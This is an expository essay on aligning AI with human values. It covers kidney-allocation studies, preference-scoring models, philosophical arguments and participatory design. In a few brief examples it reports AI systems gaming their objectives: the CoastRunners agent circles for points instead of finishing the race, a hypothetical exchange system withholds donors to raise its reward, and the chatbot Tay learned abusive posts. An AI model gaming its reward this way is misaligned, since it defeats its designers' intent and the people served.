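# Aligning AI with human values: how moral philosophy, participatory design and machine learning approach the problem

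## What value alignment is and which fields study it

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Computer scientists, philosophers and designers all work on it, but often mean different things by the phrase. Computers already help decide who gets a kidney, and that decision shows why the work needs more than one kind of expertise.

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with only one of them, so the other stays unmatched. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, point out that the standard algorithm maximises the number of transplants and leaves ties like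 this to the details of the software. They worked out how to break such ties deliberately.

Suppose one of the two competing patients is 30 and the other is 70. The first question is whether age may count at all, which is a question about the right standard. The second is what patients, donors and the public think about age, a factual question that someone has to answer by asking or observing people. The third is how the software should weigh age against everything else in every pool of patients it will process, which is an engineering question. These questions are easy to confuse because a single number in the code can look like an answer to all three.

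Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to list four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Age was listed 80 times as a legitimate attribute and 10 times as an illegitimate one, probably in part because the instructions had mentioned it as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers dropped all less popular attributes, including whether the patient had dependents. They used the remaining three to create eight fictional patients, each aged 30 or 70, drinking once a month or five times a day, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then considered all 28 possible pairs and picked who should get the kidney. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank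 was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%.

The researchers turned these answers into weights and simulated five years of the exchange. The new algorithm matched about 62% of pairs overall, the same as the old one, but it matched the most favoured kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not recommend their weights for a real exchange, where choosing weights would need input from patients, donors and surgeons.

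The United States has attempted something similar for kidneys from deceased donors. In a 2022 exercise, 431 people compared the attributes of transplant candidates two at a time (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). Medical urgency ranked highest and living near the donor hospital lowest. Federal law and ethics documents supplied the standard for judging the answers, a balance of equity and utility, but do not specify how much each should count. By early 2025, the responsible committee had ten attributes serving five goals and was working with researchers at MIT on the weights for a composite score (Temple, 2025, *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*). The score has since stalled because the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), after reviewing cases in which organs had gone to patients out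 of sequence, told the transplant network to pause related work on the new scoring policies (HRSA, 2026, *A Year in Review*).

### Choosing the values and building them in

The philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment into a normative part and a technical part. The normative part is deciding which values or principles, if any, a system should have. The technical part is encoding them so that the system reliably does what it ought to do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", which is that the two parts can be handled separately, with engineers building a machine that can accept any values and philosophers supplying the values later.

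Part of his doubt concerns technical methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This suits moral theories in which people should also maximise something, such as happiness in utilitarianism. Rights are harder to fit into this method, because they rule out certain acts however much good those acts would do in total. If so, choosing a technical method already favours some values over others.

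Gabriel also argues that a system that learns from people still depends on normative choices. Someone has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. People's behaviour and beliefs cannot by themselves settle what they ought to do, because people could be mistaken.

One technical decision in the kidney study was also a moral one. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the survey weights only to choose among solutions that reach that number. It therefore never saves one patient whom the public prefers instead of two others. Freedman and colleagues chose this rule because their participants had compared single patients, never groups of different sizes. But saving the greatest number first is a substantial moral principle, and nobody had asked the participants about it.

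### Values, preferences, principles, rewards and policies

A *value* is something a person considers important, such as safety or freedom, that guides their choices across many situations. Designers use the word in a similar sense. Philosophers often use it more strictly to mean what ought to be promoted in the world, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) explains. A survey can discover what people consider important, but showing that those things ought to be promoted takes an argument.

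A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, stated in words or shown by a choice. A *moral principle* is a general statement of what one ought or ought not to do, offered with a justification.

Two people might both give the kidney to the 30-year-old for different reasons. One wants each organ to yield as many years of life as possible, while the other thinks everyone deserves a fair chance of reaching old age. Their shared preference hides this difference in values unless the case changes. If the younger patient had an illness that left five years to live and the older patient could expect ten, the person who counts years would switch, but the other might not. Someone else might feel drawn to the younger patient but believe on principle that a public system must not rank people by age. Freedman and colleagues asked participants to pick a patient every time, so such a principle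 would have been hard to detect in the answers.

Tzeng and Dignum (2025) note in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that different values can lead to the same behaviour, and that the same value can lead to different behaviour. In their example, two people both want what is good for the community, but one defends a polluting factory because it provides jobs and the other opposes it because of the pollution.

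The other two terms come from machine learning. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a learning system is designed to make the total as large as possible over time. A *policy* here is the rule a person or system uses to pick an action in each situation. The kidney algorithm does not learn from rewards, but its weights play a similar role, and the matches it would make in each possible pool are in effect its policy.

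Suppose an engineer used those weights as rewards for a learning system that ran the exchange for years. The system might learn to hold back an easily matched donor today in case a higher-scoring patient arrives next week, because this increases its total reward over time. Participants had only compared two patients for one kidney, so none of them had expressed a preference for such a delay.

Different rewards can also lead to nearly the same policy. The weights in the kidney study ran from 1 down to 0.003. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced weights between 1 and 0.993, in the same order, the matches hardly changed. An observer who saw only the matches could not have told which weights produced them. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour.

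### From comparisons to scores

Getting from preferences to a reward function takes some arithmetic. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise comparisons (questions that show two options and ask which is better) into a score for each option. If option A has the score sA and option B the score sB, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores are 2 and 1, the higher-scoring option has a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, since only the gap matters. In practice, the researcher starts with the recorded choices and uses a computer to search for the scores that make them most probable. Developers of language models do the same with people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

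Freedman and colleagues write the formula with positive strengths p, so the chance of choosing A is pA/(pA + pB). The two versions are identical if s is the natural logarithm of p. In their worked example, 100 people compare three patients. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, while b beats c 58 times. The fitted strengths for a, b and c are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. The fit is close but not exact because only the relative strengths matter, so there are just two adjustable numbers to fit three percentages.

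Such scores measure how consistently participants chose one patient over another. In the real survey, the favourite patient had a strength of 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission had 0.24. Participants chose the first very consistently, but they may not have thought saving that patient was four times as important, because people can be consistent about small differences. The scores also don't show how much participants disagreed. A 63% win rate could come from 63 people who are certain and 37 who are certain of the opposite, or from 100 people who all waver, and the model gives both groups the same score.

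### What each field contributes

Moral philosophy uses arguments, principles and judgements about cases to develop standards and the reasons for them, such as an account of why age may or may not count when two patients need one kidney. It usually relies on others to find out what people believe and to make a standard precise enough for a machine. For example, "balance equity and utility" does not rank two patients until someone attaches numbers to it. Gabriel wants principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection, and finding out whether they do also requires work outside philosophy.

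Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Designers draw on what those people say in interviews, workshops and surveys, and on how they react to early versions. The process produces requirements and priorities, and sometimes a decision not to build the system. Participatory design and a related method, value-sensitive design, both need engineers who can carry out the result and some standard for whom to invite and what to do when participants disagree. In the American kidney exercise, 65% of participants worked at transplant hospitals and 10% were patients. Larkin reports the results once with every person counting equally and once with every group counting equally, but the participants' answers cannot establish which method is fairer.

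Machine learning starts from large amounts of data, mostly records of behaviour and comparisons, and produces reward functions, policies and working systems. Researchers in the field tend to assume that someone else has settled, or will settle, whose values the data should represent. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 widely cited alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Some researchers do say whose preferences they used. Smart and colleagues quote Ouyang and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and wrote in 2022 that they had aligned it to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

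These percentages need careful interpretation. Smart and colleagues found their papers by following citations from four well-known works on training models with human feedback, so we would expect many of the papers to rely heavily on preferences. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value.

The fields overlap. Freedman and colleagues describe their kidney exchange method as a hybrid of the top-down approach to machine ethics, which starts from a moral theory, and the bottom-up approach, which starts from examples.

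### A field without an agreed definition

A broader review reached a similar verdict by another route. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March, examined 172 papers. They coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all of them, labelling passages by topic, and then coded 85 papers in full. Six themes emerged:

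- the motives for value alignment and the approaches to it
- the challenges, such as expressing priorities and implementing ethical theories
- values themselves, including how they change and how to combine them
- cognitive processes in humans and AI
- teamwork between humans and artificial agents
- the design and development of aligned systems

The papers McKinlay and colleagues reviewed often did not define value alignment, and the definitions they did give conflicted. Some authors meant matching a machine's objective to a person's, some named a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and some meant the fit between social norms and values. Many papers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The wider literature may be vaguer still, because the reviewers had set out to include only papers that attempted a definition.

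They themselves define alignment as a continuing process between people and machines that involves identifying values, putting them into practice, and correcting the result as values and circumstances change. This definition fits the kidney case reasonably well, since both medicine and public opinion change. It also makes alignment harder to test, because no single measurement could show that a system has achieved it.

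McKinlay and colleagues found much more technical work than normative work, but their method made that likely. They searched only for papers tagged as computer science (some carried other tags too), and they favoured papers about implementation when choosing which to code in full. They would have missed most of the work that philosophers and designers publish in their own journals. Their search also ended in November 2023, before most of the research on aligning large language models. One person did the coding.

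Later work suggests that the imbalance has lasted. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of research that treats alignment as a social as well as a technical problem, finds that even this research concentrates on technical optimisation and safety constraints. Measurement is also underdeveloped. McKinlay and colleagues found no shared test scenarios for comparing alignment methods. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* that until October 2026 there was no validated questionnaire for how well users think a system matches their values. They built one with 13 items, using responses from 607 people, and confirmed its structure with another 259. It measures whether users think that a system understands their values and whether they see those values in what it does, but it cannot establish whether they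 are right about the system.

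## Starting from moral principles

Many people who come to alignment from moral philosophy think it has to start from a justified standard, because facts about what people do, want or believe cannot by themselves show what a system ought to do. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out in *Taking Principles Seriously* that an argument with only factual premises cannot validly lead to a moral conclusion. Dishonesty would not be right even if few people were honest. Likewise, a record of a million people's choices does not establish that a machine ought to choose as they did.

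A developer could fill the gap with a general premise, such as "machines ought to adopt the values that people display". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) rejected this premise in an earlier version of their argument, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They note that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have practised slavery. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to converse from Twitter users, began posting racist and misogynistic messages after some users sent it similar ones.

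Removing bad examples from the data helps, but then the system's values depend on what the developer considers bad. The same researchers describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Those pedestrians were polite, but on a crowded New York street the wheelchair might have learned to jostle. Training only on the judgements of professional ethicists doesn't avoid the problem either, because experiments have found that irrelevant details sway ethicists' judgements about cases much as they sway everyone else's.

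The argument establishes that every alignment method needs a moral premise, but that premise need not come from a philosophical theory. It could be that a system ought to follow rules that the people it affects have agreed on, in which case developers would be back to asking people. Kim and colleagues also rely partly on moral intuitions themselves, since they count on their readers' conviction that slavery and cheating are wrong.

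### Six possible targets

Suppose an AI system manages Tom's bank account, and he tells it to move everything left at the end of the month into savings. His rent is due the next day. Gabriel distinguishes six things that a system could align with, and each could lead it to do something different with Tom's money.

| Target | What the system follows | What it does with the money |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tom's literal words | Moves all of it into savings, so the rent payment fails |
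| Expressed intentions | What Tom meant | Keeps back the rent and saves the rest |
| Revealed preferences | What Tom's behaviour suggests he prefers | Sends it to a betting site, because Tom has emptied his savings to bet every month this year |
| Informed (ideal) preferences | What Tom would want if he were rational and informed | Pays off a credit card whose interest rate Tom has never checked |
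| Interests | What is objectively good for Tom | Pays for dental treatment that Tom needs but would refuse even if he knew the risks |
| Values | What the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Repays Tom's sister, who lent him money and cannot pay her own rent without it |

Gabriel finds problems with the first five. Literal instructions go wrong because people rarely say everything they care about. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast system will meet situations nobody has formed an intention about.

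Behaviour is easier to observe, but many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and everyday choices reveal little about what people want in rare events such as emergencies. Gabriel's deeper worry is that revealed preferences have no clear moral authority. People choose things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may also come to want less than they deserve.

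Asking what Tom would want if he were informed and rational removes some of these errors. But someone has to decide how to correct his actual preferences, so the method no longer relies on observation alone. A well-informed person who reasons perfectly could also still want to hurt someone. Using Tom's interests instead partly avoids this problem, and people broadly agree that health, security, education and relationships are good for them. But stealing might be in Tom's interest, and we can know what is good for him without knowing what he owes his sister.

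Gabriel therefore prefers the last target, values, which he defines as what is good and ought to be promoted. He accepts that a system would in practice have to follow people's beliefs about what is good. Principles based on such beliefs can combine the other targets. His example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A system following it might repay Tom's sister and then save the rest of the money as Tom intended. It would also let him bet the rest if he told it to, so anyone who thinks the system should stop Tom from harming himself would need a different principle.

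### Fair ways to choose principles

Philosophers have never agreed on which moral principles are right, and Gabriel does not expect them to. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning. He takes this point from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way for people to choose principles for AI while keeping their different beliefs, and he considers three.

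One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people already share for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have helped to prevent suffering. But rights not to be harmed, which have the widest support, give little guidance on what a system should try to achieve. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, so someone would have to work out what they require of a machine.

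Published codes of AI ethics show only limited consensus. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, though the meanings of these terms varied between documents. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, whom Gabriel quotes, thinks the codes are too vague to guide action and hide deep disagreements.

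Another approach uses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and suggests, more tentatively, that they would want it to stay open to human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this idea, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

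The remaining approach is to combine people's views using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual judgements into collective ones. A system could continuously combine people's preferences, but no method of combining rankings satisfies every reasonable condition. Alternatively, people could discuss and vote on the principles themselves. Gabriel thinks voting could give principles legitimacy, because people would have actually endorsed them.

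This only partly answers the objection. All three approaches assume that people are free and equal, a moral claim that some reject, and choosing among the approaches is another moral decision. Still, people who will never agree on a complete theory of ethics may find it easier to agree on a procedure, much as political opponents can accept the same election.

### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

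Gabriel and other researchers at DeepMind tested the second approach on real people. For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people online in the United Kingdom for five studies and excluded 407 who failed questions about the instructions.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants thought the bots were human. Some fields had many trees and others few, and each tree a participant harvested added to a small cash bonus. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. One was "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the fields with many trees, and the other was to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. A control group knew their fields before choosing,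 while the others chose behind the veil of ignorance and learned their fields afterwards.

Each odds ratio below is the odds that participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, divided by the same odds for the control group. For example, if half the control group chose this principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | People recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
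|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with the harvest shown in charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same as study 1, but preregistered | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game, preregistered | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

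The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and their effects are much smaller than the effect in study 1. For study 5, Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to reason effectively about a moral principle that nobody has described to them in words. Even so, people behind the veil in that study mentioned fairness more often than the control group did when explaining their choices. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" in the other studies may simply have hinted at the generous answer.

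After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The most interesting participants are those whose first choice had helped them but would now put them at a disadvantage. Of these participants in study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group did. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that choices made behind the veil are more stable when they favour the worst-off. But part of the gap among those who chose to help the worst-off may have a simpler explanation: control participants in poor fields had a selfish reason to make that choice, so we would expect many to drop it once they had a rich field.

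The researchers also looked at why people chose as they did. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. But participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the result, so some may have called their choice fair because they had already made it. In study 4, people behind the veil tended to help the worst-off even though the other players were bots with nothing to gain, which is hard to explain as concern for others.

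Participants in Weidinger's studies had only two principles to choose from, so nobody could choose a compromise. In older experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups behind a veil favoured raising total income as long as nobody fell below a minimum. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments with groups of AI agents. The agents favoured the same compromise even more consistently than people had, but the results varied with the language model and with the language used to describe the agents' personas. These findings suggest that some of Weidinger's participants might have chosen differently from a longer list, but they do not show whether the effect in her studies would recur with other people.

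Philosophers also disagree about what people ought to choose behind the veil. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would seek the greatest overall return. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* continues the dispute by arguing against a recent defence of a form of utilitarianism. That defence depends on people reasoning as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Experiments can inform this moral debate but cannot settle it, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge of their own evidence. The is–ought argument applies to their participants' choices too. Those choices carry moral weight only if choosing behind a veil is a fair procedure, and that claim needs its own defence.

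### From a principle to a test

A moral principle may be too abstract to run as code, even when people agree on it. Kim and colleagues address this by using the principle to derive a *test proposition*, a factual statement that must be true if an action is to be ethical. They then use data to help determine whether it is true.

The method begins with an *action plan*, a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Kim and colleagues then apply three principles, each of which sets a necessary condition for acting ethically:

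- **Generalisation:** you must be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while your reasons still hold.
- **Utility:** you must be able to believe rationally that no other available action that satisfies the other two principles would do more good in total.
- **Autonomy:** you must not knowingly interfere with another person's ethical plans without their informed consent.

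These principles are based on the idea that reasons do not depend on who you are. If I am justified in stealing a watch because I want one and can get away with it, so is anyone else with the same reasons. But if everyone stole for those reasons, shops would tighten security and I could no longer get away with it, so my plan fails the generalisation test.

One of their examples concerns the software for a self-driving ambulance. Its designer, *a*, considers using the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. Let C(a) mean that an ambulance under *a*'s control can arrive sooner by using them, and A(a) that *a* will have the ambulance use them. The action plan is

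C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

The arrow means that *a* regards the first statement as justifying the second. Applying the generalisation principle gives this test proposition:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The symbol ∀x means "for every agent x", ∧ means "and", P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The formula means that the designer can rationally believe it possible for every ambulance to use its siren whenever this would save time, even on routine trips, while sirens still save time.

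Whether this is true depends on other drivers. Researchers could ask them whether they would still make way if they heard sirens all day from ambulances with no emergency. If most would start ignoring the sirens, that is evidence that the proposition is false and the plan unethical. The designer could then test a narrower plan, such as using the siren only in emergencies. If drivers would still make way, the original plan would pass this test but also have to satisfy the other two principles. Researchers would be asking drivers only what they would do, not whether constant sirens are right.

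People's opinions can still matter as facts. Pushing into moving traffic from a side street is dangerous where nobody expects it, but in some places drivers do expect it. A survey of local views can help show which way of joining traffic does the most good.

Another of their examples shows a weakness in how their principles handle probability. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a crash, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, even if a safe stop is improbable, because it is at least possible that the car behind will stop in time. By the same reasoning, the driver would have to brake even if this were 99% likely to kill a family in the car behind. The utility principle could not change the answer, because only braking passes the autonomy test.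 Real driving software would need a principled way to deal with probabilities.

Kim and colleagues note that action plans have the if–then form that programmers use. An ordinary car runs on more than 100,000 lines of code, so they see no reason a long list of rules should be unmanageable. Software could also generate most of the test propositions, though this is harder for the utility principle. But someone still has to state the reasons behind each plan at the right level of generality, since a small change in wording can change the verdict. The method also requires the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to follow explicit rules, and Kim and colleagues did not build or test such a system. Developers of language models have used abstract principles differently, by training a model on a written constitution instead of translating each principle into logic.

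### Choices in which neither option is better

A well-justified standard may still fail to rank two options. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this happens all the time, and that current AI design ignores it. In a February 2025 talk that Cheng summarises in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she described two mistakes about human values. One is to replace a value with a measurable stand-in, as when a hiring algorithm picks the best candidate by how closely their CV resembles those of current staff. The other is to assume that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang argues that in a hard choice the options are *on a par*, meaning that people can compare them but none of those three relations holds.

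Suppose you cannot say whether a career in law or in philosophy would be better for you. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But many people would still be unable to say which was better, which suggests that the careers were not equal to begin with.

If Chang is right, the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent hard choices. It gives every option a single number, so any two options must be equal or one must score higher. Suppose people split evenly between two kidney patients. The model would treat the patients as equal, and a tiny advantage for one would be enough to rank that patient higher. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) makes the related argument that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot recognise when options are incommensurable.

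Critics can reply that hard choices only reflect uncertainty. You may not know which career you would enjoy more, and a small pay rise does little to reduce that uncertainty. Chang's *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter for a book on AI and morality, distinguishes the two by when we may flip a coin. This is acceptable when we are merely uncertain, but she thinks the way the options compare never makes it acceptable in a hard choice. Her view is plausible for deciding whether to have children, but much less so for choosing between cereal and a doughnut, which her talk also gave as an example of a hard choice.

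Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. People can then *commit* to an option, which in her view gives them a new reason to prefer it. Even a machine that predicted the commitment perfectly could not take their place, because the new reason would exist only if they actually committed. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang, to build simplified models that work this way. In recruitment, for instance, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would decide which values mattered most.

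Passing close cases to people could make sense even if Chang is wrong about parity, since people may have knowledge the machine lacks. But designers would have to decide how close two options must be before the system refers the choice to a person. If hard choices are as common as Chang believes, a system that makes thousands of decisions a day could refer more cases than any committee could consider.

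## Starting from the people a system affects

Chang would involve people when a machine reaches a hard choice. Participatory designers want to involve them much earlier, before anyone has decided what the system will do or whether to build it.

One reason to start from the people a system affects is that they know things about it that its developers do not. Boston had software to set school start times in a way meant to reduce racial disparities, but residents objected and the city never adopted it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to officials and developers overlooking other values and constraints that mattered to the people affected.

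People may also discover what they value only when they have to make a concrete design choice. In the food-donation project that Lee and colleagues describe, one volunteer sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, until they wrote down a rule and decided that size should not matter. A survey at the start would have recorded a preference that the volunteer later gave up.

Finally, people may have a right to a say in systems that affect them, whether or not their input improves the results. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call this the normative case for participation, as opposed to the instrumental case that participation leads to better systems. On the normative view, kidney patients could object to an algorithm designed without them even if it gave the results they wanted. This is the kind of moral premise that Kim and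 colleagues think every alignment method needs. It resembles a common defence of democracy, that people should have a say in the rules they live under.

### From Scandinavian workplaces to value-sensitive design

Participatory design began as workplace politics. Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere* traces it to four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories in 1970, where computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers studied what automation was doing to workers. Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* credits the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union with the pioneering work. Unions that understood new machines could bargain over them, which fit the movement's commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that workers should share control over how their workplaces run.

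In the early 1980s, a project called UTOPIA brought researchers together with the Nordic graphic workers' unions to design computer tools for newspapers. Typesetters can hardly put some of their everyday skills into words, so interviews alone would have missed much of what they needed. The researchers therefore built mock-ups, including wooden mice, paper menus and a cardboard laser printer, which the workers used to lay out pages. Bauhaus Dessau, a German design foundation, describes the mock-ups as the project's breakthrough. UTOPIA also produced a pilot tool for the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, but *Co-operative Design*, a later review by the project's researchers, describes the experience and the methods as the main results.

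Participatory designers still work this way, with role-play, storytelling and prototypes that participants help to make. But large American companies took up the methods in the 1970s and 80s for a different purpose. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) recounts that these companies wanted better products at lower cost, and that the people who helped with the design did not necessarily benefit.

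Value-sensitive design, which dates from 1996, starts from values instead of workplace power. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the method into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which researchers repeat as a design develops. One early case study examined a large screen used as a "window" in an office. The screen might improve the workers' well-being, but it raised questions about the privacy of people in the public space outside.

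In the conceptual investigation, a researcher works out whom the technology affects, which of their values are at stake and where those values conflict. The people affected by the office window include passers-by who never use the screen but might appear on it. In the empirical investigation, the researcher interviews, surveys or observes these people. Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* also includes work on laws and policies in this investigation. In the technical investigation, the researcher analyses how well existing mechanisms support the values and designs new ones where they fall short. For example, blurring the picture might protect the passers-by, but someone would then have to check whether the office workers still enjoyed it.

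Early projects often began with a researcher's own list of values, which later designers criticised as too top-down. Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, began instead with eight Korean Christians who kept diaries of their prayers for two weeks. The researchers identified four values from the diaries and interviews: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then drew up four imaginary AI systems to assist prayer and showed them to 21 people. Participants often felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, especially when the AI guided too much of it. Tests of speed or accuracy would have missed this problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice.

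### WeBuildAI and the food donations of Pittsburgh

Neither tradition has a standard way to turn what people say into a working algorithm. Lee and colleagues tried to develop one with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that distributes surplus food. A shop or caterer calls, a dispatcher picks a shelter, food pantry or other organisation, and a volunteer drives the food there. A dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day and often made the convenient choice, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm that would reduce this work and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives.

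Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests because, according to Lee and colleagues, these clients generally know little about how the service works and the non-profit had no contact details for them.

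Earlier interviews had produced a list of factors that people considered relevant. The researchers kept eight, including travel time, the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood and the time since an organisation last received food. Each participant then answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons of possible recipients. From the answers, a computer estimated how much weight each participant gave to each factor. If x₁, x₂ and so on are an organisation's values on the factors, scaled from 0 to 1, its score for participant i is

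score = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

where the βs are that participant's weights. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 0.6 for poverty and −0.4 for travel time. An organisation with 0.8 for poverty and 0.5 for travel time scores 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28. Another with 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14, so the model prefers the first. The method is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, but because it gives weights to factors and not just scores to options, it can rank organisations that the participant has never compared.

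In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the first model. Finally, the 15 who completed every session saw both models without being told which was which and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model learned from comparisons, and the other five chose their own rules.

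For the 14 participants with full results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to new comparisons, and the written rules predicted 78%. Many participants had updated the learned model last, which probably gave it an advantage. One participant chose his written rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. A developer who picked the more accurate model for him would have overridden his considered view.

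How people were asked also influenced what they said they cared about. One staff member thought of daily operations and prioritised travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons as more realistic, though neither set of answers clearly reflected her "real" values.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available organisations. The algorithm turns each rank into points and adds them up, a method called the Borda count. Participants discussed how much each group's votes should count, and all but one thought this should depend on the group's role. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the non-profit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members shared the 46%, each had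 about five times as much voting power as a participant from a recipient organisation. A dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations and makes the final decision.

Participants mostly liked the result. All of them said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in the non-profit. Seeing the models also corrected some assumptions. Staff had expected volunteers to care mainly about short drives, but many gave other factors as much weight. However, one volunteer trusted the non-profit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. These reactions come from a small group of volunteers talking to the researchers who had built the system with them, so they may be more favourable than those of the wider community.

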